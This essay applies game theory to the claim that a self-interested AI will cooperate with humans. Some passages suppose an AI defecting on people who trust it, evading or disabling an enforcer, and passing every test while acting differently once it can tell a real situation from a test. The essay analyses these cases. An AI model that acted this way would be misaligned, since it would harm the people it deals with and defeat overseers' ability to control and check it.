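# Dominant strategies, equilibria and the argument that AI will cooperate with humans

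## What do "dominant strategy", "Nash equilibrium" and "evolutionarily stable" each claim?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Its best-known problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate with the other or defect, that is, betray the other for private gain. Some writers on artificial intelligence draw a hopeful conclusion from the study of this game. In its simplest form, their argument is that a clever, self-interested AI will work out what serves it best, that cooperation is the dominant strategy, and that the AI will therefore cooperate with us even if nobody has managed to give it good values.

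In game theory, "dominant" has an exact meaning, far stronger than "wise" or "successful". Someone who uses the word may mean that cooperating is each side's best choice as long as the other cooperates, which is a claim about equilibrium. Or they may mean that a community of cooperators can resist intruders who use other strategies, which is a claim about evolutionary stability. These claims need different evidence, and establishing one does not establish the others.

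### The game and its payoffs

Historians usually credit the prisoner's dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

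Numbers can replace the sentences, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the payoffs T, R, P and S. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation, here 5) and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker" payoff, 0). Two cooperators each get R (reward, 3), and two defectors each get P (punishment, 1). Any game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors add the condition that R exceeds the average of T and S, as it does here (3 against 2.5), so that two players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

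The payoffs stand for whatever the player cares about, which need not be its own comfort. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems would face the same dilemma as a greedy one if it ranked the four outcomes in this order.

### Best whatever the other side does

Write u(s, t) for the payoff to a player who uses strategy s against an opponent who uses strategy t. A strategy is a full plan of play; in a game played once, it is simply a move. Strategy s is strictly dominant if

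u(s, t) > u(s′, t) for every alternative s′ and every strategy t of the other player.

Strict dominance is a demanding claim because it must hold for "every strategy t", whether the opponent is shrewd, foolish, spiteful or inattentive. It is false if some alternative earns at least as much against even one opposing strategy. Defection is strictly dominant in the table because it earns 5 rather than 3 when the opponent cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 when the opponent defects.

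A weakly dominant strategy earns at least as much as each alternative whatever the opponent does, and strictly more in at least one case. Lowering P from 1 to 0 in the table makes defection only weakly dominant, because both moves then earn 0 against a defector. A player who is sure that the other will defect therefore no longer loses anything by cooperating.

### Best given what the other side does

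A best reply is a much more modest thing. Strategy s is a best reply to t if

u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every alternative s′,

where t is now one given strategy of the other player. When s is a best reply to t and t is a best reply to s, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The name comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose their moves at random with fixed probabilities.

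Driving is the standard example. Two drivers approaching each other get a payoff of 1 each if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 if they choose differently and collide. Left is the best reply to left, so "everyone drives on the left" is an equilibrium. Driving on the left is not a dominant strategy, because right is the better reply to a driver who keeps right. "Everyone drives on the right" is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't favour either one.

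A strictly dominant strategy is the best reply to whatever the other player does, so when both players have one, the pair is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium, because in any other pair at least one player would gain by switching. Nash noted more generally that no equilibrium can contain a strictly dominated strategy. Weak dominance does not guarantee a single equilibrium. For example, in the altered table with P = 0, a cooperator who meets a defector cannot gain by switching, so one player cooperating while the other defects is an equilibrium, as is mutual defection (own working).

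The implication does not run backwards, even when a game has just one equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third move, "neither", to the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 put in, a player earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other plays "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Neither** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

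Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here, but defection is not dominant, because against "neither" a cooperator earns 5 and a defector only 3. Predicting defection therefore depends on the opponent being sensible, as well as on one's own payoffs. "Neither" always earns less than defecting, so a sensible opponent won't play it, and once it is ruled out, defection is best.

According to the same entry, the two notions coincide when each player has only two moves. This is true of symmetric games, where both players face the same payoffs, but not of all games, and a game between a human and an AI could easily be asymmetric. For example, the AI could have the payoffs in the first table while the human prefers mutual cooperation (5) to exploiting a cooperator (3), with 1 and 0 for the other outcomes as before. The AI still does better by defecting whatever the human does, because the human's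 goodwill doesn't change the AI's payoffs. The human would cooperate with a cooperator, but expects the AI to defect and so defects in self-defence. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though defection is dominant only for the AI (own working).

### Best once nearly everyone does it

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy to a wide readership in 1973, in a paper on why animals fight as they do. They had in mind a large population whose members meet at random in pairs, with payoffs that stand for reproductive success. Nearly all members use one strategy, σ, and a small fraction ε use some other strategy, μ. The average payoffs are then

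for the established members: (1 − ε) u(σ, σ) + ε u(σ, μ)

for the newcomers: (1 − ε) u(μ, σ) + ε u(μ, μ).

Strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every different μ, the established members earn more whenever ε is small enough. With few newcomers about, almost every meeting is with an established member, so the first terms decide the matter unless they are equal. That gives the two-part condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). For every μ other than σ,

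either u(σ, σ) > u(μ, σ), or u(σ, σ) = u(μ, σ) and u(σ, μ) > u(μ, μ).

Either way, u(σ, σ) is at least as large as u(μ, σ), so an evolutionarily stable strategy is always a best reply to itself, and a population that uses it is in equilibrium. But a strategy can be a best reply to itself without being evolutionarily stable. In a game where two players each choose A or B, and each earns 2 if both choose A and 1 otherwise, "everyone plays B" is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone still earns 1. But newcomers who play A earn as much as the B-players when they meet one, and earn 2 when they meet each other, so they spread and eventually take over. Nash included a game of this kind in his paper and labelled its inferior equilibrium an example of instability, two decades before biologists defined evolutionary stability.

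The failure requires a tie, because a strategy that does strictly better against itself than any alternative does against it is evolutionarily stable. Left-driving meets this condition. In a population with a fraction ε of right-drivers, left-drivers average a payoff of 1 − ε and right-drivers ε, so the custom holds until right-drivers make up half the traffic (own working). Right-driving is also stable where it is the custom. So a strategy can be evolutionarily stable without being dominant, and a game can have several such strategies or, like rock-paper-scissors, none.

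A strictly dominant strategy, however, is always evolutionarily stable. In a population that plays the single prisoner's dilemma, with a share p of cooperators, a cooperator averages 3p and a defector 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p (own working). Defectors score higher at every value of p, so cooperators dwindle from any starting share.

Ties matter a good deal for cooperation because different cooperative strategies often earn the same payoffs. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the example of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat is an equilibrium strategy if the game is repeated enough, but it is not evolutionarily stable, because players who always cooperate do just as well among tit-for-tat players as the tit-for-tat players do themselves.

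### What each claim would tell us about an AI

If cooperation were strictly dominant for an AI, we could predict its behaviour without knowing how humans would behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument from dominance requires only that a player know its own payoffs. The computer scientists Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) similarly note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that a player in the prisoner's dilemma can choose its best reply without knowing anything about the opponent, though in their example, as in the table above, the best reply is to defect. A proof that cooperation was dominant would therefore be very good news, because a competent AI would cooperate even if humans were suspicious, disorganised or hostile.

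The claim that cooperation is a dominant strategy for AI is suspect because, taken literally, it implies that a self-interested AI would do best to keep cooperating with people who cheated it at every turn. Someone arguing from self-interest shouldn't want to say that. They more plausibly believe that cooperation benefits an AI because humans will return it. That reason depends on the other player's strategy, which makes this a claim about equilibrium.

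An equilibrium supports a prediction only when expectations match. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) identified what knowledge is enough to guarantee that players are in equilibrium. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the other will do, so each choice is by definition a best reply to the other. Usually, though, players have only expectations about each other. For two players, they proved that if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other expects, then those expectations form an equilibrium. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by luck. But examples in the paper show that the theorem fails if any one of the conditions is dropped.

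Even when the conditions hold, players can end up in the worse of two equilibria. In one of their illustrations, two players could earn 2 each by coordinating on one pair of moves and 1 each by coordinating on another. Each knows what the other will do and chooses rationally, yet they earn only 1 each. Something similar could happen between humans and an AI. If "both cooperate" and "both defect" are both equilibria, it is as rational for the AI to defect when it expects us to defect as it is to cooperate when it expects us to cooperate. To conclude from "cooperation is an equilibrium" that the AI will cooperate, we also need evidence about what the AI believes we will do, and some reason to think we will do it.

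Evolutionary stability is even further from a prediction about a single machine. In the basic model, nobody deliberates. A strategy becomes more common because those who use it leave more copies, and payoffs matter only because they affect how many copies are left. This process need not involve genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "evolution" can mean change in beliefs and norms over time, and firms in a market could copy the AI systems that do well and retire the rest. We might then use a result about stability to predict which kinds of system would last, but not whether a particular system would keep an agreement with its operators.

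Two assumptions in the definition of evolutionary stability also fit AI poorly. The first is that newcomers arrive in small numbers, whereas a company can release a great many copies of a new model at once. The second, in the basic form of the definition, is that everyone is playing the same game for the same payoffs, which may well not be true of humans and AI systems.

### "Dominant" as a word for winning

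In everyday English, the dominant firm or species is the one that has outcompeted the others, and writers easily carry this sense over to games. A 2004 blog post on trust in Silicon Valley is a typical example. Its author describes computer tournaments in which programs play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly, and calls the winning programs' approach, a kind of tit for tat, "the dominant strategy".

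The author then adds, correctly, that a program's success depends heavily on which other programs are in the pool. But a strategy that is best only against a certain mix of opponents is by definition not dominant. Against an opponent who always defects, a tit-for-tat player loses the first round by cooperating and would have earned more by defecting from the start. The tournament winner had the highest total score against the programs that happened to enter. Whether an AI should copy it depends on which opponents the AI expects to meet.

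## Can cooperation be the dominant strategy in a single prisoner's dilemma?

Cooperation cannot be the dominant strategy in a single prisoner's dilemma, because defection is. Defecting earns a player T − R = 2 more than cooperating would if the other player cooperates, and P − S = 1 more if the other defects. Defection is therefore also better when the player is unsure what the other will do. If the player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, the expected gain from defecting is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p (own working). This is always at least 1, and it is largest when the player is certain the other will cooperate.

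Whatever the particular numbers, cooperation is strictly dominant only if R exceeds T and S exceeds P, and a prisoner's dilemma requires the reverse. Calling cooperation the dominant strategy in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a contradiction, though cooperation may still be dominant in the situation the speaker has in mind if that situation is a different game. Whether humans and an AI would face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is a factual question, and people can sometimes change the payoffs.

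### What a fine would change

Suppose that somebody fines every defector an amount f, in the same units as the payoffs. Defecting then earns 5 − f against a cooperator and 1 − f against a defector, while cooperating still earns 3 and 0. Three sizes of fine give three different games (own working):

| Fine | Defecting on a cooperator (cooperating earns 3) | Defecting on a defector (cooperating earns 0) | Result |
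|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Defection is dominant |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Each does best by doing the opposite of the other |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Cooperation is dominant |

The boundaries are 1 and 2 because those are the two gains from defecting that the fine has to cancel. With a fine f between them, the game becomes chicken, named after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It has two equilibria in which one player defects and the other cooperates. With a fine of 1.5, the defector earns 3.5 and the cooperator nothing. There is also an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability f − 1, here one half (own working). So a fine in this range may reduce defection, but it also gives each player a reason to appear committed to defecting.

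When the fine is above 2, cooperation is dominant. A player would then cooperate even with a known defector, because it cooperates to avoid the fine, regardless of how the other side behaves.

Whether a fine makes cooperation dominant also depends on which defections it punishes. If an enforcer fined only players who defect on a cooperator, a fine above 2 would make cooperation the best reply to cooperation, but defection would still be the best reply to defection (own working). Cooperation therefore wouldn't be dominant. The game would be a stag hunt, which has two equilibria, one good for both players and one safe.

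An enforcer has to collect the fine, as courts do when people break contracts. If the enforcer catches only one defector in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 to have the same effect on a player who cares about average payoffs. The fine must also apply to both sides. If the enforcer can fine humans but not the AI, humans will cooperate and the AI will earn 5 by defecting on them (own working). An AI that can evade or disable the enforcer still faces the original payoffs, so defection remains its dominant strategy.

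### What caring about the other side would change

Sympathy, like a fine, can make cooperation dominant, but it needs no enforcer. Suppose a player values each unit the other earns at a fraction w of a unit of its own. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3w, against 5 for defecting, so cooperation is better once w exceeds 2/3. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5w, against 1 + w, so cooperation is better once w exceeds 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant for a player who cares about the other more than two-thirds as much as about itself (own working). But this player is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the payoffs in money or years in prison are unchanged.

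The AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that this is why the textbook story misleads people. Most of us would feel bad about sending an accomplice to prison for years, so when a teacher tells us to imagine being selfish prisoners, we go on looking for a way to bring about mutual cooperation. He replaces the accomplice with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the one substance that can cure them is also good for making paperclips. Humans and the AI must work together to produce it, and each has a single chance to grab more than its share, which destroys some of the substance. The outcomes are:

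| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The two sides have never met and won't meet again. The AI comes from another universe and cares only about paperclips there, so humans can't bribe or threaten it with paperclips here. Defecting saves a billion more people whatever the AI does, and few readers will feel they owe the AI two paperclips if it means losing a billion lives. The AI is in the same position with the roles reversed. If both sides defect, they get one billion lives and one paperclip, whereas if both had cooperated they would have got two billion lives and two paperclips.

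A commenter who teaches game theory objected that payoffs are already supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. Yudkowsky agreed with the definition, but thought that students could not absorb it until they had an example where it was true.

The example also raises a problem for the hope that self-interest will make an AI cooperate even if it lacks good values. If an AI cooperates because it cares about people, somebody has succeeded in giving it at least some good values. An AI that doesn't care may well have the payoffs of a true prisoner's dilemma, in which defection is the dominant strategy.

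Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments that he had never said he would defect. He is among a minority who think rational players may sometimes cooperate even when the payoffs are exactly those of a prisoner's dilemma.

### If both sides reason alike

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players should both cooperate, according to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014). Both players face the same problem and know that the other is rational, so they will reach the same conclusion. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so both should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called players who reason this way "superrational".

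Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, retells Hofstadter's version of the prisoner's dilemma with 20 players. Each can either add $2 to everyone else's winnings or take $5. Taking the $5 leaves a player $5 better off whatever the others do. Yet if all 20 reason alike, they seem to be choosing between $38 each and $5 each.

The argument doesn't require the players to be perfect copies. If a player thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when q is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent (own working). This calculation treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other's, an approach philosophers call evidential decision theory.

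Causal decision theorists reply that a player's choice may be evidence of what the other player will do, but doesn't affect it. Defecting therefore still gives a higher payoff, whatever the other player chooses. On this view, a player who cooperates to make its twin's cooperation more likely is accepting a lower payoff in exchange for mere evidence that the twin will cooperate.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential reasoning favours taking one box, while causal reasoning favours taking both. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis defended taking both because the choice cannot change whether the million is already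 there. Leslie (1991) took the opposite view in the case of a person with an exact double, arguing that the person's action guarantees the double's and that a guarantee is as good as a cause for getting things done. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent of philosophers favoured two boxes and 20 per cent one, with specialists in decision theory leaning especially towards two. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much stronger than the case for it.

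Even if one should cooperate with one's copies, that doesn't make cooperation dominant. Oesterheld, who thinks one should, says that defection is still the dominant strategy against them. He thinks a rational player shouldn't always follow a dominant strategy. Dominance compares two moves while holding the other player's strategy fixed. If perfect copies can only make the same move, cooperation does better in every case that can occur, but this isn't dominance, because the other's move can't stay fixed while one's own changes. The argument for cooperating with copies shows at most that one should cooperate with those who choose as one does, while a claim of dominance would have to cover everybody else as well.

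The argument's conditions are demanding for an AI facing humans. The AI must reason evidentially, or by some other theory that gives weight to such correlations, and it must believe that its choice and ours are correlated. Believing that we are likely to cooperate is not enough. Let a be the chance that humans cooperate if the AI does, and b the chance that they cooperate if it defects. Cooperating is better for the AI only if 3a > 1 + 4b. With b at 0.2, a must be above 0.6. With b at 0.5 or more, a would have to exceed 1, so no correlation is strong enough (own working). The argument therefore gives an AI no reason to cooperate if it expects people to trust it whatever it does.

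Knowledge of the other side can also destroy the correlation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' replies and tells each of them, with great accuracy, what the others will choose. A player who has been told this learns almost nothing more about the others' choices from its own, so the evidential reason for cooperating disappears, even if everyone else has cooperated. He suggests that people's ordinary understanding of psychology often has a similar effect, and thinks that the conditions for superrationality are usually not met on Earth. An AI with a very good model of human behaviour would be in the same position as a player who has been told the others' choices.

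Two AI systems are much better candidates. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software is routinely copied, so an AI may well meet a copy or near-copy of itself, whereas people almost never do. Even an AI that follows causal decision theory would bind itself today to cooperate if it knew that someone would copy it tonight and make it play against the copies tomorrow, because its decision today causes what the copies will do. Humans are not copies made from the AI, so this gives it no reason to bind itself to cooperate with us.

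### If each side can react to the other

Letting one player see the other's move before choosing doesn't lead to cooperation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if they helped each other with the harvest, but the second farmer, once helped, has no further reason to return the favour. The first farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. In our table, the player who moves second earns 5 rather than 3 by defecting on a first mover who has cooperated. The first mover would cooperate with someone who was sure to copy its move, but copying cooperation is not in the second mover's interest.

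What the farmers lack is a way to make a conditional promise that holds. Computer programs might supply one, because a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, asks what happens if the players don't choose moves themselves, but each submit a program that reads the other's program and then moves. Suppose both submit a program that works like this:

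1. Compare the other program's text with my own.
2. If they are the same, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Each program's move now depends on the other program's text, and unlike Hume's second farmer, neither player can change its choice after seeing the result.

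The arrangement is brittle because two programs that do the same thing but differ in wording will defect on each other. As LaVictoire and colleagues put it, a population of such programs would amount to a war between incompatible cliques.

It also permits results that few would call cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any combination of payoffs that the players' independent, possibly random, moves could produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure whatever the others did. In our table that minimum is 1. So there is an equilibrium in which humans always cooperate and the AI cooperates only 40 per cent of the time, giving humans an average of 1.2 and the AI 4.2. If humans submit any other program, the AI's program defects and they get at most 1, so they have no reason to switch (own working).

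### Cooperation by proof

LaVictoire and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate with unfamiliar opponents. Their simplest one, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot works in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by encoding them as statements about numbers. Provided that these axioms prove only true things, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

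It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other is waiting for the same kind of proof. Mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", the theorem states, then the system can prove X itself. With A for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first", the argument goes as follows:

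1. Because of how the programs work, a proof of A makes the second FairBot cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, a proof of B makes A true.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each.
3. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then A and B are both true. Peano arithmetic can prove this much by inspecting the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".

Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate. They don't need to have the same source code, or even be written in the same programming language. A real program can't search forever, but the result still holds if each searches only proofs up to a sufficiently large length. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. To earn more than 3, a player would have to defect while the other player's FairBot cooperated, which can't happen.

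FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot would never find a false proof and cooperate with a defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it defects against unconditional cooperators.

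They defend this behaviour with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold could stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate, put its host in hospital and perhaps start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the virus is "cooperating" unconditionally in a prisoner's dilemma, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it. They add that things would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond. An AI without sympathy for us might view humans who trust it unconditionally in much the same way as we view the virus.

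Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a still simpler program that needs no proofs. It cooperates 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. This occasional automatic cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other for ever. Two of them always cooperate with each other. A program that always defects would average only 1.04 against one of them (own working).

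### Why no program is dominant

These results refute the claim that self-interested players must always defect in a one-shot game. Once programs can read each other, always defecting is no longer dominant, because it earns 1 against FairBot, while submitting FairBot would have earned 3. But no cooperative program is dominant either.

For any program p, somebody could write an opponent that defects if it reads the text of p and cooperates with every other program. Against this opponent, p earns at most 1, while a program that always defects earns 5. If p is itself that program, the same program with a blank line added earns 5. So p is not the best choice against every opponent, and no program is dominant, even weakly (own working). Programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators also fail because defecting is the best reply to an unconditional cooperator.

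Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, no program the other submits can earn more than 1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that this holds however much or little the programs can see of each other. Letting programs read each other gives the players a way to cooperate, but each player still has to expect the other to use it.

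### Can humans be read?

Language models can already write programs for such games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). People, however, have no source code to submit, and LaVictoire and colleagues write that our ability to read each other's minds bears "only the slightest analogy" to their set-up. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

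Humans' ability to read the AI would not be enough to secure cooperation. Suppose we could inspect an AI perfectly, but it could not tell whether we were going to cooperate or defect. Its move could not depend on ours, so we would earn more by defecting, whatever its code. An AI that understood this would defect too, and mutual defection would be the only equilibrium outcome (own working). We would be in the position of Hume's second farmer, who sees what his neighbour has done but cannot bind himself.

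An AI that reads humans imperfectly might still give them reason to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that humans are at least "translucent", since we often predict one another successfully. Suppose an AI cooperates whenever it judges that the humans will cooperate, and its judgement is right with probability q. Humans who are going to cooperate have an expected payoff of 3q, and humans who are going to defect have an expected payoff of 5 − 4q. Cooperation is better for them if q is above 5/7 (own working). This is the same threshold as in the argument about similar reasoners, but a causal decision theorist can accept this argument because what the humans are like affects what the AI does.

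That calculation assumes that people's intentions do not change after the AI has read them. The encyclopedia raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention when the player could gain by dropping it. A program carries out its instructions, but a person can sincerely intend to cooperate and then change their mind. People must also be able to read the AI, or it will have the same reason to defect that we would have if it could not read us.

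Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what it will do without changing what the other side observes. When both players can do this, every pure program equilibrium leads to an equilibrium outcome of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Testing an AI from outside doesn't rule out such deviations, because an AI that passes every test can still behave differently in a situation the testers didn't try, if it can tell that situation from the tests. Nor can an AI rule out such deviations in people by judging their past behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues found in simulations that equilibria could sustain more cooperation when transparency increased, but they haven't proved that this always holds.

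Organisations may be easier to read than individuals. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, observe that one company can read another's bylaws much as one program reads another's code. A government that published binding rules about how it would treat AI systems might be easier for an AI to read than any of its citizens. But bylaws leave room for discretion, and officials can break them. LaVictoire and colleagues think governments and corporations may resemble the programs they study more than people do, but doubt that the results carry over straightforwardly.

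Even when rules are fully legible, their consequences can be hard to foresee. Critch and colleagues asked what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues have solved this problem for their formal system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. No opponent can exploit the program that requires proof of cooperation, so that program must be the one that defects. The other program cooperates and earns nothing, however long the two are allowed to search for a proof.

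## Does repeating the game make cooperation dominant, or only possible?

Hume's second farmer has no reason to return a favour once his own corn is in. If the two men will still be neighbours next year, he has a reason to help, because otherwise he may have to bring in every later harvest alone. Repetition can therefore lead selfish players to cooperate even if they can't read each other's intentions or sign a contract. But it makes cooperation a best reply only to certain strategies, so cooperation is still not dominant.

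In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players move, see each other's moves, and then play another round with probability δ, the continuation probability. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a δ of 0.5 gives two rounds on average and a δ of 0.9 gives ten. Payoffs in the next round count for δ times their value, payoffs in the round after that for δ² times, and so on. A player who earns x in every round expects x/(1 − δ) in total.

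The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether δ measures the chance of another round or how much a player values the next round's payoffs relative to this round's. Both may apply at once, so an AI that expects another round with probability 0.9 and values that round's payoffs at nine-tenths of this round's should use a δ of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 (own working).

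### No strategy is best against everyone

Against ALLD, the strategy that always defects, any strategy that opens with cooperation earns 0 in the first round and at most 1 in every later round. ALLD would have earned 1 in every round against the same opponent. The cooperative strategy therefore earns at least 1 less in total than ALLD would, however large δ is and whatever it does after the first round (own working). So no strategy that opens with cooperation is dominant, including tit for tat, unconditional cooperation (ALLC) and any cleverer one that an AI might devise.

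The loss from playing tit for tat against a defector can be small. With δ at 0.99, tit for tat earns 99 and ALLD earns 100. Risking one point in a hundred may well be sensible, but that depends on there being a fair chance that the other player will reciprocate.

Strategies that open with defection are not dominant either when δ is high. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. A player who opens with defection against it earns 5 in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, for a total of at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ). A player who always cooperates with it earns 3/(1 − δ), which is more whenever δ exceeds 0.5. When δ is 0.9, the defector earns at most 14 and the cooperator earns 30. No strategy is therefore dominant when δ exceeds 0.5, because opening with cooperation is a mistake against ALLD and opening with defection is a mistake against grim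 trigger (own working).

When δ is below 0.2, however, defection stays dominant. Cooperating in any round immediately lowers a player's payoff by at least 1. At best, it later brings a partner to exploit for ever, at 5 a round instead of the 1 from mutual defection. That gain of 4 a round is worth 4δ/(1 − δ), which is less than 1 when δ is below 0.2. ALLD is then a best reply to every opponent, though only weakly dominant, because a strategy that would cooperate only in circumstances that never arise earns just as much (own working).

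The bound is exact, though showing this requires an unusual opponent, one who defects in the first round, then cooperates for ever if you cooperated in that round and defects for ever if you didn't. At any δ above 0.2, your best response is to cooperate once and then defect for ever (own working). A δ of 0.2 means an average of only 1.25 rounds, so hardly any ongoing relationship has a dominant strategy.

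### When both players know which round is the last

If both players instead know from the start exactly how many rounds they will play, constant defection is not a dominant strategy. In a two-round game against tit for tat, defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, while cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8 (own working). Writers sometimes describe constant defection as dominant in this case, however. The abstract of Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls it the "unique, dominant-strategy Nash equilibrium".

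Every equilibrium leads to defection in every round. Suppose some equilibrium included cooperation. After the last round in which either player cooperates, both defect and each earns 1 a round. A player who cooperated in that last round could have defected instead, gaining 1 or 2 immediately, and kept defecting afterwards. Punishment could not have pushed its later earnings below the 1 a round it was going to get anyway. That player could have done better by defecting, so the strategies were not an equilibrium (own working).

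In a Nash equilibrium, a player's plans for situations that never come up don't have to be best replies. For instance, a plan to cooperate if the other player cooperated in round 15 can still be part of a best reply to ALLD, because ALLD never cooperates. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard in 1975. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies must be best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories the players don't expect.

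Backward induction shows that only constant defection meets this standard when the number of rounds is known. In the last round, neither player's choice can affect later play, so both defect. In the round before, they know they will both defect in the last round whatever they do now, so they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

In a sequel to his one-shot example, Yudkowsky has humanity and the paperclip maker play exactly 100 rounds, with human lives at stake in each. With our table's payoffs, constant defection would give each side 100, while constant cooperation would give each 300. Yudkowsky does not believe that two rational players must accept constant defection. He would cooperate with the paperclip maker if he thought it would take only one box in a Newcomb's problem where he was the predictor. He also thinks it is inconsistent to accept defection in a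 single round and then look for excuses not to accept it over 100 rounds.

There is good reason to treat the two cases differently, though. In a single game, the argument for defecting uses only a player's own payoffs. In the 100-round game, ALLD isn't dominant, so the argument also needs premises about what the other player will do, what it expects, and what it thinks is expected of it. For example, if the paperclip maker played tit for tat, humans would earn 104 by always defecting and 302 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting (own working).

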